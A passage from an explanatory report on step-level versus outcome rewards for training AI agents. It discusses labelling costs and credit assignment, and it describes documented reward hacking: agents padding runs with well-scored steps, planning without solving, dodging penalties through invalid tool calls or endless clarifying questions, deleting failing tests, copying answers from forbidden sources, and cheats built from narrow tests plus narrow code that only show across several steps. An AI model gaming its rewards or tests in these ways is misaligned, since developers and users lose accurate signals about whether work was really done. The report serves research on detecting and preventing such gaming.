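Labelling 50 steps in 30 minutes takes 36 seconds per label, so a human outcome check is cheaper only if it takes less than that. A program can check outcomes without human labour, but the 49,000 extra runs still cost money. If each run costs more than about 20 cents in computing, outcome labels are more expensive overall, even with free checking.

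The factor of 50 is a worst case, and real tasks may be much easier. The rates also leave out constants, so a team can't use them to work out whether it needs 1,000 runs or 100,000. The rates grow steeply partly because the total reward ranges from 0 to H, so a fixed ε is a stricter requirement for longer runs. If coming within 10% of the maximum total is good enough, the rates become 100H² and 100H, but their ratio is still H.

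The theory also assumes that step labels match the true rewards, but people make mistakes. A reward model built on a capable language model can already distinguish good work from bad fairly well, so it may need far fewer labels of either kind.

A team can calculate how much step ratings must reduce the number of runs to save rater time, rather than rely on the worst case. If raters must read the run either way, the reduction has to exceed about 13%, because 26 minutes is 87% of 30. If a person can check the result in two minutes, the number of runs has to fall by a factor of more than 15.

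### Choosing which runs to label

Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label makes step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. The estimate comes from a simulation in which their large process reward model (PRM) provided the labels in place of human annotators. A small PRM first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The team compared how quickly performance rose with the number of labelled solutions, with and without this selection.

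A saving of that size would cut the 500 hours in the budget to about 190. However, the largest selected set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because its solutions were too similar. Retraining the small PRM during the selection was unstable and brought no improvement. Convincing mistakes may also take people longer to find, and a simulation without human raters can't measure that extra time.

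This way of choosing runs can miss gaming, because a run that cheats its way past a test has a "right" answer and so can be chosen only as part of the 20%. A team worried about gaming would need to label more of the runs that passed.

Grouping runs by task can also save time. In *CodeTracer* (2026), each annotator labelled all the runs of a task, which came from 15 combinations of models and agent programs. If a task takes 15 minutes to understand and each run takes another 10 to read, labelling a single run takes 25 minutes, but labelling 15 runs of the same task takes only 11 minutes per run on average. However, an annotator who misunderstands the task may mislabel all 15. Two people independently labelled a sample and agreed well on the critical step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73.

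### Labelling every k-th step

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies labeling at regular intervals, a middle option between rating every step and rating only the result. In its model, evidence about whether a step was good keeps only a fraction η of its strength with each later step, until the next label. The number of runs needed to judge the hardest step grows in proportion to 1/η^g, where g is the longest stretch without a label. When evidence fades at a constant rate, even spacing keeps g as small as possible. If it fades faster in some parts of the process, the labels should be closer together there.

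Suppose that η is 0.9, that 100 runs would be enough if no evidence faded, and that each check takes two minutes, including the one at the end. Emadi's formulas give these minimums for a 50-step task:

| Checks before the end | Longest gap in steps | Runs | Checking time per run | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 19,403 | 2 minutes | 647 |
| 1 | 25 | 1,393 | 4 minutes | 93 |
| 4 | 10 | 287 | 10 minutes | 48 |
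| 9 | 5 | 169 | 20 minutes | 56 |
| 49 | 1 | 111 | 100 minutes | 185 |

Checking after every tenth step is the cheapest of these schedules. Even a single check halfway through saves most of the cost of relying on the final result alone.

The ranking changes if the rater has to read everything between checks. If reading takes 25 minutes per run and each judgement takes six seconds, rating every step takes 56 hours in total. Rating every tenth step takes 122 hours, because it needs more runs and saves almost no time on each. Labelling every k-th step is therefore useful mainly when the rater can judge the work from its current state, for example by running a half-finished program.

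The right spacing also depends on η, which a team would have to estimate for its own agent. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage factory process with 10,000 test items, final inspection can reveal problems up to 72 stages back if η is 0.90, but only 47 if it is 0.85. The factory therefore needs no intermediate check at 0.90 but at least one at 0.85.

Repeated runs from the same point are a poor substitute for checks because they tend to contain the same mistakes. When Emadi had a language model continue solutions to grade-school problems many times from the same point, the continuations together were only about as informative as two independent ones.

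Emadi's growth rates are exponential in the length of the gap, whereas Ren and Xie's main result is polynomial in the number of steps. Emadi says the rates differ from such polynomial results because coverage gets exponentially worse with length in the processes this model describes. The experiments used synthetic chains and grade-school mathematics, and agents with tools may behave differently.

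### Letting models draft the labels

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model answers the same questions about each step as the human annotator. The model takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call. People can change its answers, and the tool records whether each answer came from a person or the model. In a small test on six runs, two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers. This figure doesn't measure how much time people save or how often both models are wrong.

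Drafts mainly reduce the time spent judging, which is less than the time spent reading. In the invented 50-step run, even perfect drafts would save only five of the 30 minutes if the rater still read everything. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed errors that a model had already flagged, with the full run on screen, and still took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per coding run.

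Larger savings require people to skip the steps that the model approves, which is risky because models tend to approve too many. Even the best model judge found only 43% of the wrong steps in Wan's data, so people who read only the flagged steps would miss more than half of the errors. The models' draft labels can also influence people who read every step, which may explain part of the five-point drop in agreement that Fan and colleagues saw when people worked without them.

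Models that judge whole runs have a similar bias. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges and found that they accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a set of hard cases, mostly runs that human annotators had disagreed about, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%. The most reliable judges were also too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require, so Sun and colleagues trained smaller judges that cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading models and came close to their accuracy.

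A program can label steps without human help if the designers build the task around known answers. Ma and colleagues created virtual escape rooms out of small problems, such as calculating the result of a short piece of code and adding it to a thermometer reading. Because the program had the right answer to every part, it could label all the actions in 5,200 runs. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the failures occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so a label for the puzzle's result would have missed them. This method works only for tasks whose correct steps the designers can specify in advance, which rules out most open-ended work.

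### When almost every answer is "approve"

Rating every step also means approving a great many of them, about 91% in Wan's data, so overall accuracy can hide a serious loss of attention. In a 50-step run with four wrong steps, a careful rater who finds three of them and approves everything else is 98% accurate. A tired rater who finds only one is still 94% accurate but misses three errors instead of one. A better test is to insert steps with known mistakes and count how many the rater catches. Sun and colleagues made annotators write reasons for their verdicts, partly to discourage snap judgements, but doing this for every step would greatly increase the judging time.

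Users of coding agents face a similar problem when the agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. If nearly all the requests are harmless, people may start approving them out of habit, which is often called *approval fatigue*. These approvals are permissions rather than training labels. Users give them before seeing the action's result, and may do so just to get on with the work. A developer who treated the approvals as step ratings would teach the agent which requests people allow, including those they never read.

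## What happens when training adds up step scores

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the step ratings and trains the agent to maximize the total. An agent that decides when to stop can raise its total by taking more steps that score well, whether or not they finish the task.

### Ten approved steps against three

Suppose a rater gives +1 to every sensible action in the date-parser task. In one run, the agent reads the issue, rewrites the parser to handle every format, and runs a broad set of tests, which pass, for a total of 3. In another run, the agent spends ten steps on actions such as reading the issue, the parser, the documentation and the programs that call the parser, listing the formats in use, and summarising its findings. It doesn't change any code, but each action is reasonable preparation for a repair, so the total is 10.

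Discounting later scores narrows the gap, but the longer run still has the higher total at every discount factor γ above 0. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 6.5 and 2.7.

A large enough bonus for solving the task can make the short run score higher than the ten-step run. At γ = 1, the bonus must exceed 7 points. If the agent could collect +1 forever, its discounted total would be 1/(1 − γ), and finishing would score higher only if the last step added a bonus above γ/(1 − γ). That is 9 points at γ = 0.9 and 99 points at γ = 0.99. With a bonus of 99, the step ratings the developer paid for have little influence on training.

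Subtracting 1 from every score makes an approved step worth 0, which removes the reward for padding. But each mistake then scores −2, so an agent facing a hard task can lose fewer points by giving up at once. A better fix would be to give useless steps no credit, as Fan and colleagues do with their neutral mark. This depends on how well raters recognise useless steps, and Fan and colleagues' model judges often marked neutral steps as correct.

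### Praise as a signal and praise as income

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) described this problem before language-model agents existed and called it the *positive circuits* problem. A positive circuit is a loop of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent can earn an unlimited total by repeating the loop, so reaching the goal, which ends the episode, can never earn as much. At γ = 0.99, repeating a loop that averages half a point per step still earns a discounted total of about 50 points.

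Circuits arise easily because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone later examined the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines in a game.

They then used reward models learned from 19 of the car trainers to train new agents with different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The agents had learned to collect reward very well, but the more predicted human reward they collected per attempt, the worse they generally did at the task. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles.

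Those trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have praised differently if their agents had considered future reward too. In a second experiment, 42 people each taught an agent to navigate a 30-square grid, and each agent learned with one of five discount factors. Again, agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the agents that did. Some trainers adapted, and most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

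Knox and Stone found that the problem largely disappeared in the grid when the agent went straight back to the start after reaching the goal and could collect more praise on another attempt. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. The fix was less reliable for agents that updated their estimates mainly for squares near their current position. Language-model agents are probably more like these, since they learn from their own runs.

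People may score steps in a way that rewards an agent for going in circles, because they mean praise as a comment on the step rather than a reward to be added up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The owner gives the dog a biscuit each time it moves along the path towards the house. If the dog takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", it will learn the route, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep turning back to repeat the walk and never go inside.

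According to Ho and colleagues, the owner can break the loop by giving a biscuit only when the dog enters the house, or by punishing each backward step enough to cancel the reward for the forward one. People who thought of rewards as something the learner tries to accumulate would do one or the other. In three sets of experiments with virtual dogs, including one in which people taught learning algorithms interactively, participants were strongly biased towards using rewards as signals instead.

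If raters of agents do the same, their +1 at step 3 means that step 3 was right. Adding it to the other scores treats it as a reward for the agent to accumulate, which the rater never intended. A person who noticed the dog turning back might also stop giving it biscuits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) cites evidence that the rewards people give depend on the learner's overall behavior, not just on its current situation. A reward model trained on earlier ratings won't make that adjustment unless those ratings include cases where people withheld praise from such loops.

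### Planning without solving

*Stop Summation* shows the same failure in mathematical reasoning, with a process reward model (PRM) trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The PRM was good by the usual measure, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same labels. The researchers used its scores to train language models on about 8,000 competition problems.

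When training summed the step scores, it collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

The paper gives the figures for one solution from training, which has three steps of planning followed by six steps of working. The third column adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, with γ = 1. The last column uses the paper's alternative rule, explained below.

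| Step | PRM's score | Sum of scores from here on | Lowest-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, working | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, working | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, working | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, working | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, working | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, working | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

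When step scores are summed, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, to which the PRM gave good scores. The planning steps alone add up to 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, so the model would have scored higher by stopping before it solved anything, and it learned to do so. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it set out seven steps, from rewriting the terms to combining the results, but never substituted a number.

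### The lowest remaining score

The alternative, called PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Let w be the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps. The value of step t is then

G(t) = min(r(t), r(t+1), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Every step up to the worst one shares responsibility for it, and later steps have no effect. Developers already rank finished solutions by their lowest score, so the rule brings training into line with selection. In practice the team keeps the ordinary summing code and changes the scores first:

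r*(i) = r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / [exp(−r(1)/T) + … + exp(−r(n)/T)].

A smaller temperature T gives the lowest score more weight. At the team's setting of T = 0.1, the first five steps in the table get about −0.66 each, close to the exact rule's −0.70.

Training then remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows the best saved version of the model from each run, with its accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks.

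| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Correct final answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, lowest score | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, lowest score, plus final answers on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as checking every final answer, and runs that used it took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on Lightman's 500 problems. Adding a few checkable answers helped all three models. The largest gain, from 48.3% to 53.3%, is less solid than it looks because 4.5 of the five points come from a single benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

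Scoring a run by its lowest step score removes the reward for padding but gives no reward for finishing. If every step scores +1, a run of ten useless steps and a run of three useful ones both get a score of 1. An extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so the safest run is very short. *Stop Summation* describes three kinds of gaming that fit this analysis.

The first problem was that the model planned without solving the task, which the paper attributes to summing step scores. The second came from the *baseline*, the average that training subtracts from each score. One version of the baseline penalised responses with more steps. The program that split responses into steps looked for blank lines, so the model stopped writing them and each response counted as a single step.

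In the third kind of gaming, the model wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it did not penalize a polite opening that no answer followed. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Even with the lowest-score rule, it began at about training step 270, when the PRM's scores rose and answer accuracy fell sharply. A person who saw the whole response would not make this mistake, so this gaming would affect human raters only if they also judged steps before seeing the end.

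The checkable answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the third kind of gaming, because "Thank you" is never the right answer. But when the team doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating highly repetitive responses as wrong did not help much, because the model started to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

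### Fading out the step scores

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested step scores on an agent that used tools to edit film trailers. They built four kinds of task from 49 films and their released trailers: choosing shots, putting them in order, trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding dialogue, music and transitions (Fine Cut). They trained the agent, which was based on Qwen3.5-9B, on 716 tasks and tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films.

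Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored every turn three times as +1, 0 or −1, and the team averaged the scores. No people rated steps, so the study can show how step scores affect training but not how human raters would score an agent. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the results of the two trimming and finishing tasks, and a program compared the selected and ordered shots with the released trailer.

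The agent made eight attempts at each task. Training adjusted the probability of turn t according to

A(t) = A(result) + λ × [r(t) − m(t)] / s(t),

where A(result) measures how the attempt's result compares with the other seven, r(t) is the turn's own score, and m(t) and s(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn number across the attempts. The weight λ was 0.5. Scores from later turns do not enter the formula, so this is not a case of summing. The agent nevertheless learned to take more steps that scored well and to finish fewer tasks.

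| Training | Fine Cut | All tasks | Turns per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Result only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Result and step scores, fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Result and step scores, fading weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

When the step scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising during training, but the results got worse after update 30. The agent looked at more images and reasoned at greater length, which the judge's scores rewarded, but it often ran out of turns before delivering anything. On the shot-selection task it scored 0.482, down from 0.657 before training and close to the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every shot.

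Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused behaviour that had helped it at first. The scoring rules may also have discouraged it from finishing. The judge gave +1 for new information about the task, but 0 for an honest status report. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect another clip and get +1, while the eighth ends with a report and gets 0. By the formula, the step part is about −2.5 for ending and +0.35 for inspecting, before multiplying by λ. Inspecting can therefore score higher than ending at every turn, even though the scores are not added up. The rule against repetition didn't prevent this, since it applied only when the agent ran the same command with the same output three times in a row.

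In the last version, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to 0.06 by update 25 and reached zero at update 30. This run continued from the fixed-weight agent at update 20, so the difference between the two comes from the training after that point. It had the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on results alone.

Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from Fine Cut, where the score was 0.293 with step scores and 0.201 without them. Fine Cut runs were also the longest, averaging 65 turns when the agent learned from results alone, compared with 32 to 38 for the other tasks. They also had the most even mix of good and bad turns, and a single judgment of the whole run helps least with credit assignment when turns are mixed in this way. On the three shorter tasks, training on results alone did almost as well, averaging 0.559 compared with 0.568 with step scores.

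Each method was trained only once, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. No program could check the Fine Cut task, so those results depend entirely on the second Gemini model's judgement. The team watched the fixed-weight run go wrong before choosing when to fade the weight. Other developers could do the same only if they had a measure of results they trusted more than the step scores.

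Denser signals alone did not help. The team also trained the agent to imitate, token by token, a copy of the original model that had extra information. When the copy had the reference answers, the agent's overall score was 0.277, about the same as with no training. When the copy had suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, found a similar conflict in mathematics when they penalized wrong steps but gave no reward for correct ones. When the penalties were too heavy, the model wrote longer responses with many simple, correct steps. Its average reward per token rose while fewer of its final answers were right. Padding dilutes the mistakes, so it can raise the average even when no step earns a positive score. Xie and colleagues addressed this by giving the final answer more weight than the steps. With a weight of 2 for the answer and 1 for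 the steps, every token in a response with the right answer gets at least 1 point, more than any token in a response with the wrong answer.

### Choosing which steps get a score

A reward can also go wrong when the agent can avoid being scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, converts its users' responses into rewards to train its coding model, Composer. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours.

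At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The second case would be harder for a step rater to notice. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1. Its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. Each question may be sensible, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it worth returning to the edit, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

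In both cases Composer was avoiding penalties rather than collecting praise. But the cause was similar to that of padding, because the agent's choices determined how many scores it received and of what kind. Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks, since people trying to get work done will object. They also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, with users judging a complete result instead of each edit.

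### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Training can add up step rewards without rewarding useless steps if each step's reward is its advantage, as Jia and colleagues recommend. When a run either succeeds or fails, a step's advantage is how much the step changes the run's chance of success.

Suppose the agent starts both date parser runs with a 40% chance of success. In the shorter run, reading the issue raises the chance to 50%, the rewrite raises it to 90%, and the passing tests raise it to 100%. In the longer run, the chance stays at 40% for nine steps, then falls to zero when the agent stops at the tenth with nothing repaired.

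| Reward for each step | Total for three useful steps | Total for ten useless steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for approval | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of success after the step | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Only the last row ranks the runs correctly. Let V be the chance of success at each point. The total is

[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(H) − V(H−1)] = V(H) − V(0),

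because everything in between cancels. Extra steps that change nothing add nothing, and a loop that returns the agent to the same situation earns exactly zero. The dog would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way forward.

The cancellation requires, among other conditions, that losses count in full. If raters reward progress but don't penalize setbacks, the agent can again raise its total score by repeating the loop, and the evidence on praise suggests that many people would rate this way. Ordinary approvals are therefore not advantages, even if a developer calls them that. To score advantages, a rater would have to give 0 to a competent step that gets the agent no closer to success, and a negative score to one that undoes earlier progress.

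Discounting can also reward an agent for making progress and then undoing it. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent raises its chance of success from 40% to 90%, then undoes the work in the next step. The gain of 0.5 counts in full, but the later loss counts as only 0.45, which leaves a net reward of 0.05. Rewarding each step by γ × V(after) − V(before) instead, where V is the chance of success, removes this net reward.

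The middle terms cancel even if the estimates of V are inaccurate, as long as the same estimate is used for the value after one step and the value before the next. If the two were estimated from separate sets of rollouts, their errors would differ and the terms wouldn't cancel. The last value matters most and should be the actual result. If it were an estimate, an agent that can choose when to stop would gain by stopping wherever the estimate is too high. A PRM that gives "Thank you" a high score would make this kind of error.

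V also depends on which agent continues the run, as rollout labels in mathematics do, so the developer has to update the estimates of V as the agent learns.

Even perfect advantages measure only progress towards the result the developer checks. In the original date-parser run, the agent wrote three tests that all used the same date format. If success means passing those tests, writing them made success more likely, so the step earns a positive reward.

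## Cheating that shows only across several steps

The date-parser run leaves the parser broken, although no single action in it is obviously dishonest. A rater's ability to catch a run like this depends more on how much the rater considers than on whether the label applies to a single step or the whole episode.

### Single-step and multi-step gaming

Farquhar and colleagues define gaming, which they call reward hacking, as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In *single-step gaming*, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is an example, because one flattering reply is enough to get a high reward. In *multi-step gaming*, the agent gets a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient"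 for that total.

This definition depends on how the agent gets the reward, so it includes some cheating that a step rater could catch. For example, an agent that spends an hour looking for an answer key and then copies from it fits the definition, because neither the search nor the copying would earn the reward alone. A step rater could still catch this by rejecting the copying. Multi-step cheating is harder to catch when a rater would approve every step.

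The definition also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent writes the tests and the code in a single message, the same cheat counts as single-step gaming, and the rater sees both at once. But longer steps are harder to judge, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

Multi-step gaming can be much harder to detect than single-step gaming, for several reasons. There are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions. An early step can also make the evaluation of a later one less reliable, as when an agent writes the tests that will judge its own code. And training can find strategies that no person understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so people can judge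 a strange move by whether it leads to a win. When the score is only a rough measure of what people want, a rater may be unable to tell whether a strange strategy with a high score is a discovery or a cheat.

### Narrow tests and narrow code

Two choices matter in the date-parser run: how many date formats the tests cover, and how many the code handles. The table shows the scores for the four combinations under the rule that Farquhar and colleagues use for code, the share of tests passed minus 0.002 points per character. The example assumes that narrow code takes 100 characters and general code 200.

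| | Code handles one format | Code handles every format |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover one format | Tests pass, parser still broken (0.80) | Tests pass, parser works (0.60) |
| Tests cover four formats | Three of four tests fail (0.05) | Tests pass, parser works (0.60) |

Only the run with narrow tests and narrow code is gaming. Narrow tests do no harm if the code is general, and narrow code does little harm if broad tests expose its limits, because the agent or the user can then finish the job. Changing either narrow choice lowers the score of 0.80, so the pair fits the definition of multi-step gaming. Without the length penalty, general code would score just as well, and cheating would only save the agent work.

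Now suppose that a rater judges each step in isolation. Let a be the rating of the tests and b the rating of the code, and compare each run with the one that has broad tests and general code. Narrow tests with general code lose a(broad) − a(narrow). Broad tests with narrow code lose b(general) − b(narrow). The cheat loses

[a(broad) − a(narrow)] + [b(general) − b(narrow)],

which is exactly the sum of the other two losses. If the rater takes nothing off either of the harmless combinations, the cheat loses nothing either. No choice of numbers avoids this, because isolated ratings can't make narrow code worse after narrow tests than after broad ones. Using the lowest rating instead of the sum doesn't help, since any rating low enough to flag the cheat also flags a harmless run that contains the same step.

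A developer could accept some unfair penalties and deduct one point each for narrow tests and narrow code. The cheat would then lose two points and the harmless combinations one, so a pass mark between them would reject only the cheat. But an agent trained on the points would still learn to avoid the harmless combinations. As a general rule, penalising narrow code alone would discourage the normal practice of handling one case first and extending the code later, though it may seem reasonable here because the users wanted every format.

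Raters may ignore how steps combine because they are instructed to. In the coding task used by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rated each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. The ratings deliberately excluded coverage, so ten nearly identical tests could score as well as ten varied ones.

### A rater who has read the earlier steps

The argument against isolated ratings doesn't apply to a rater who sees the earlier steps. Such a rater can reject narrow code when the tests cover only one format and accept the same code when the tests are broad. If the rater gives −1 to narrow code after narrow tests and +1 to every other step, the two steps of the cheat total 0 and the two steps of any other run total 2.

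The same method works for any cheat that a careful reader could find in the record. The rater gives the last step the score that this reader would give the whole run, and gives every earlier step 0. The step ratings then add up to the trajectory score, so history-aware step ratings can express any judgement that a trajectory score can. But a trajectory rater who reads only the agent's closing message and sees that the tests passed will approve the cheat. Isolated step ratings fail because the rater ignores the earlier steps, not because the label is attached to a step.

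An agent can therefore cheat over several steps even though a rater who sees each step in isolation would approve all of them. A rater who also sees the earlier steps would approve every step only if they missed the connection between steps or the record lacked the evidence.

### What remains difficult

Even an attentive rater may have trouble deciding which step to penalise. A rater who has read the issue might object to the narrow tests at step 3, but that would also penalise agents that go on to write general code or add more tests. A fair rater may therefore wait until the agent writes the narrow code at step 4, and the whole penalty then falls on that step. If training uses each step's rating on its own, the agent still gets full credit for the narrow tests that made the cheat possible. If training adds later ratings to each step's own, the low rating at step 4 partly counts against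 step 3, but the agent may learn to add unnecessary steps that score well.

The rater also has to remember step 3 well enough to see what is wrong with a step that may come much later. A run of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs of steps and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody checks them all, so while reading one step the rater has to notice that it matters for another. An interface that shows only the latest action makes this harder, even if the earlier ones are a click away.

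Small faults can add up even when none is worth rejecting on its own. Suppose a rater rejects a step only if it lowers the chance of a sound result by at least 5%. Twenty steps that each lower it by 2% would all pass, but together they would lower it by about a third, because 0.98 to the 20th power is about 0.67. A finer scale would let the rater record the small losses and see their total effect, but only if the rater noticed each fault.

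In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a related problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which even the honest opponent can't find the mistake. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, yet the judge has no particular step to reject. The date-parser run may differ from an obfuscated argument, which has at least one wrong step, because every step in the run may be defensible and the fault may lie only in how the steps combine.

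### Parts that work and programs that don't

Software tests can measure how often parts that pass separately fail together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature, but not a hidden set that used the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification required such combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets.

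Their measure is the gap between the two pass rates. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. Among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. But size only weakly predicted the gap for any particular run. A trend line for the gap against size had an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

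Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, but some of it may be honest failure. An agent that tries and fails to make the features work together will leave the same gap as one that never tries, and weaker models had larger gaps. The team found both deliberate cheats and features that failed to share information. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality. The tests are only an analogy for step ratings, because they judge parts of a finished program rather than the agent's actions.

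More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents add fixes for single features without improving the structure that the features share. Each fix can raise the visible score, so a rater who relies on that score would accept it even if the program as a whole gets no sounder. One of the three search methods tested always kept the version with the best visible score. It produced the largest gap with the coding agent Codex, but with another agent, OpenCode, it did better than the method that explored several versions in parallel.

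### One bad step in a long, successful run

Raters who judge whole trajectories have the opposite weakness. Suppose an agent fixes the date parser properly in 50 steps, but at step 31 it deletes an unrelated test that keeps failing. All the remaining tests pass. A rater who checks only whether the agent fixed the parser will approve the run, so training rewards the deletion too. A rater who reads the whole run may still overlook the deletion, or decide that the other 49 steps outweigh it. A step rater has to rate the deletion separately.

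Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built games with shortcuts planted in their files. A program flags any agent that uses a shortcut, and a single flagged action is enough for the whole run to count as gamed. Across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, an average of 17.2% of runs were gamed, with each run consisting of three games. In a separate experiment with ten games of Wordle in a row, some models began to cheat only after several games, and once a model had cheated it almost always did so again. A rater who checked only the first game would often have missed the cheating. The program looks for single actions, so these results don't measure how often agents cheat by combining steps that look harmless.

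Agents on other benchmarks also tend to start cheating partway through a run, usually after doing some legitimate work. For *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently reviewed 456 runs from three public benchmarks and found gaming in 314. That share doesn't show how often agents cheat, because the team selected the runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which people had deliberately elicited cheating. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

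A single verdict also doesn't show how many times an agent cheated. Of the 314 runs, 80 contained more than one independent episode of gaming. In one task, an agent that worked out its answer and an agent that copied it from a forbidden source both got full marks, so a label based on the result would be the same for both.

The annotators also found 106 episodes, out of 419, in which the agent started by exploiting one kind of weakness and got its result through another. Someone who saw only the last action might not understand how the agent had got that far. However, the annotators did not record whether a rater would have approved each action separately, so some of these episodes may include steps that look unacceptable on their own.

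### Attempts that take dozens of steps

The longest documented attempts come from Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026). *SWE-Marathon* tested 13 combinations of model and agent program on 20 large programming tasks, running each combination five times per task with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. A language model helped audit all 1,300 runs by reading the full record, the submitted work and the test results, and scoring how suspicious each run was from 0 to 1.

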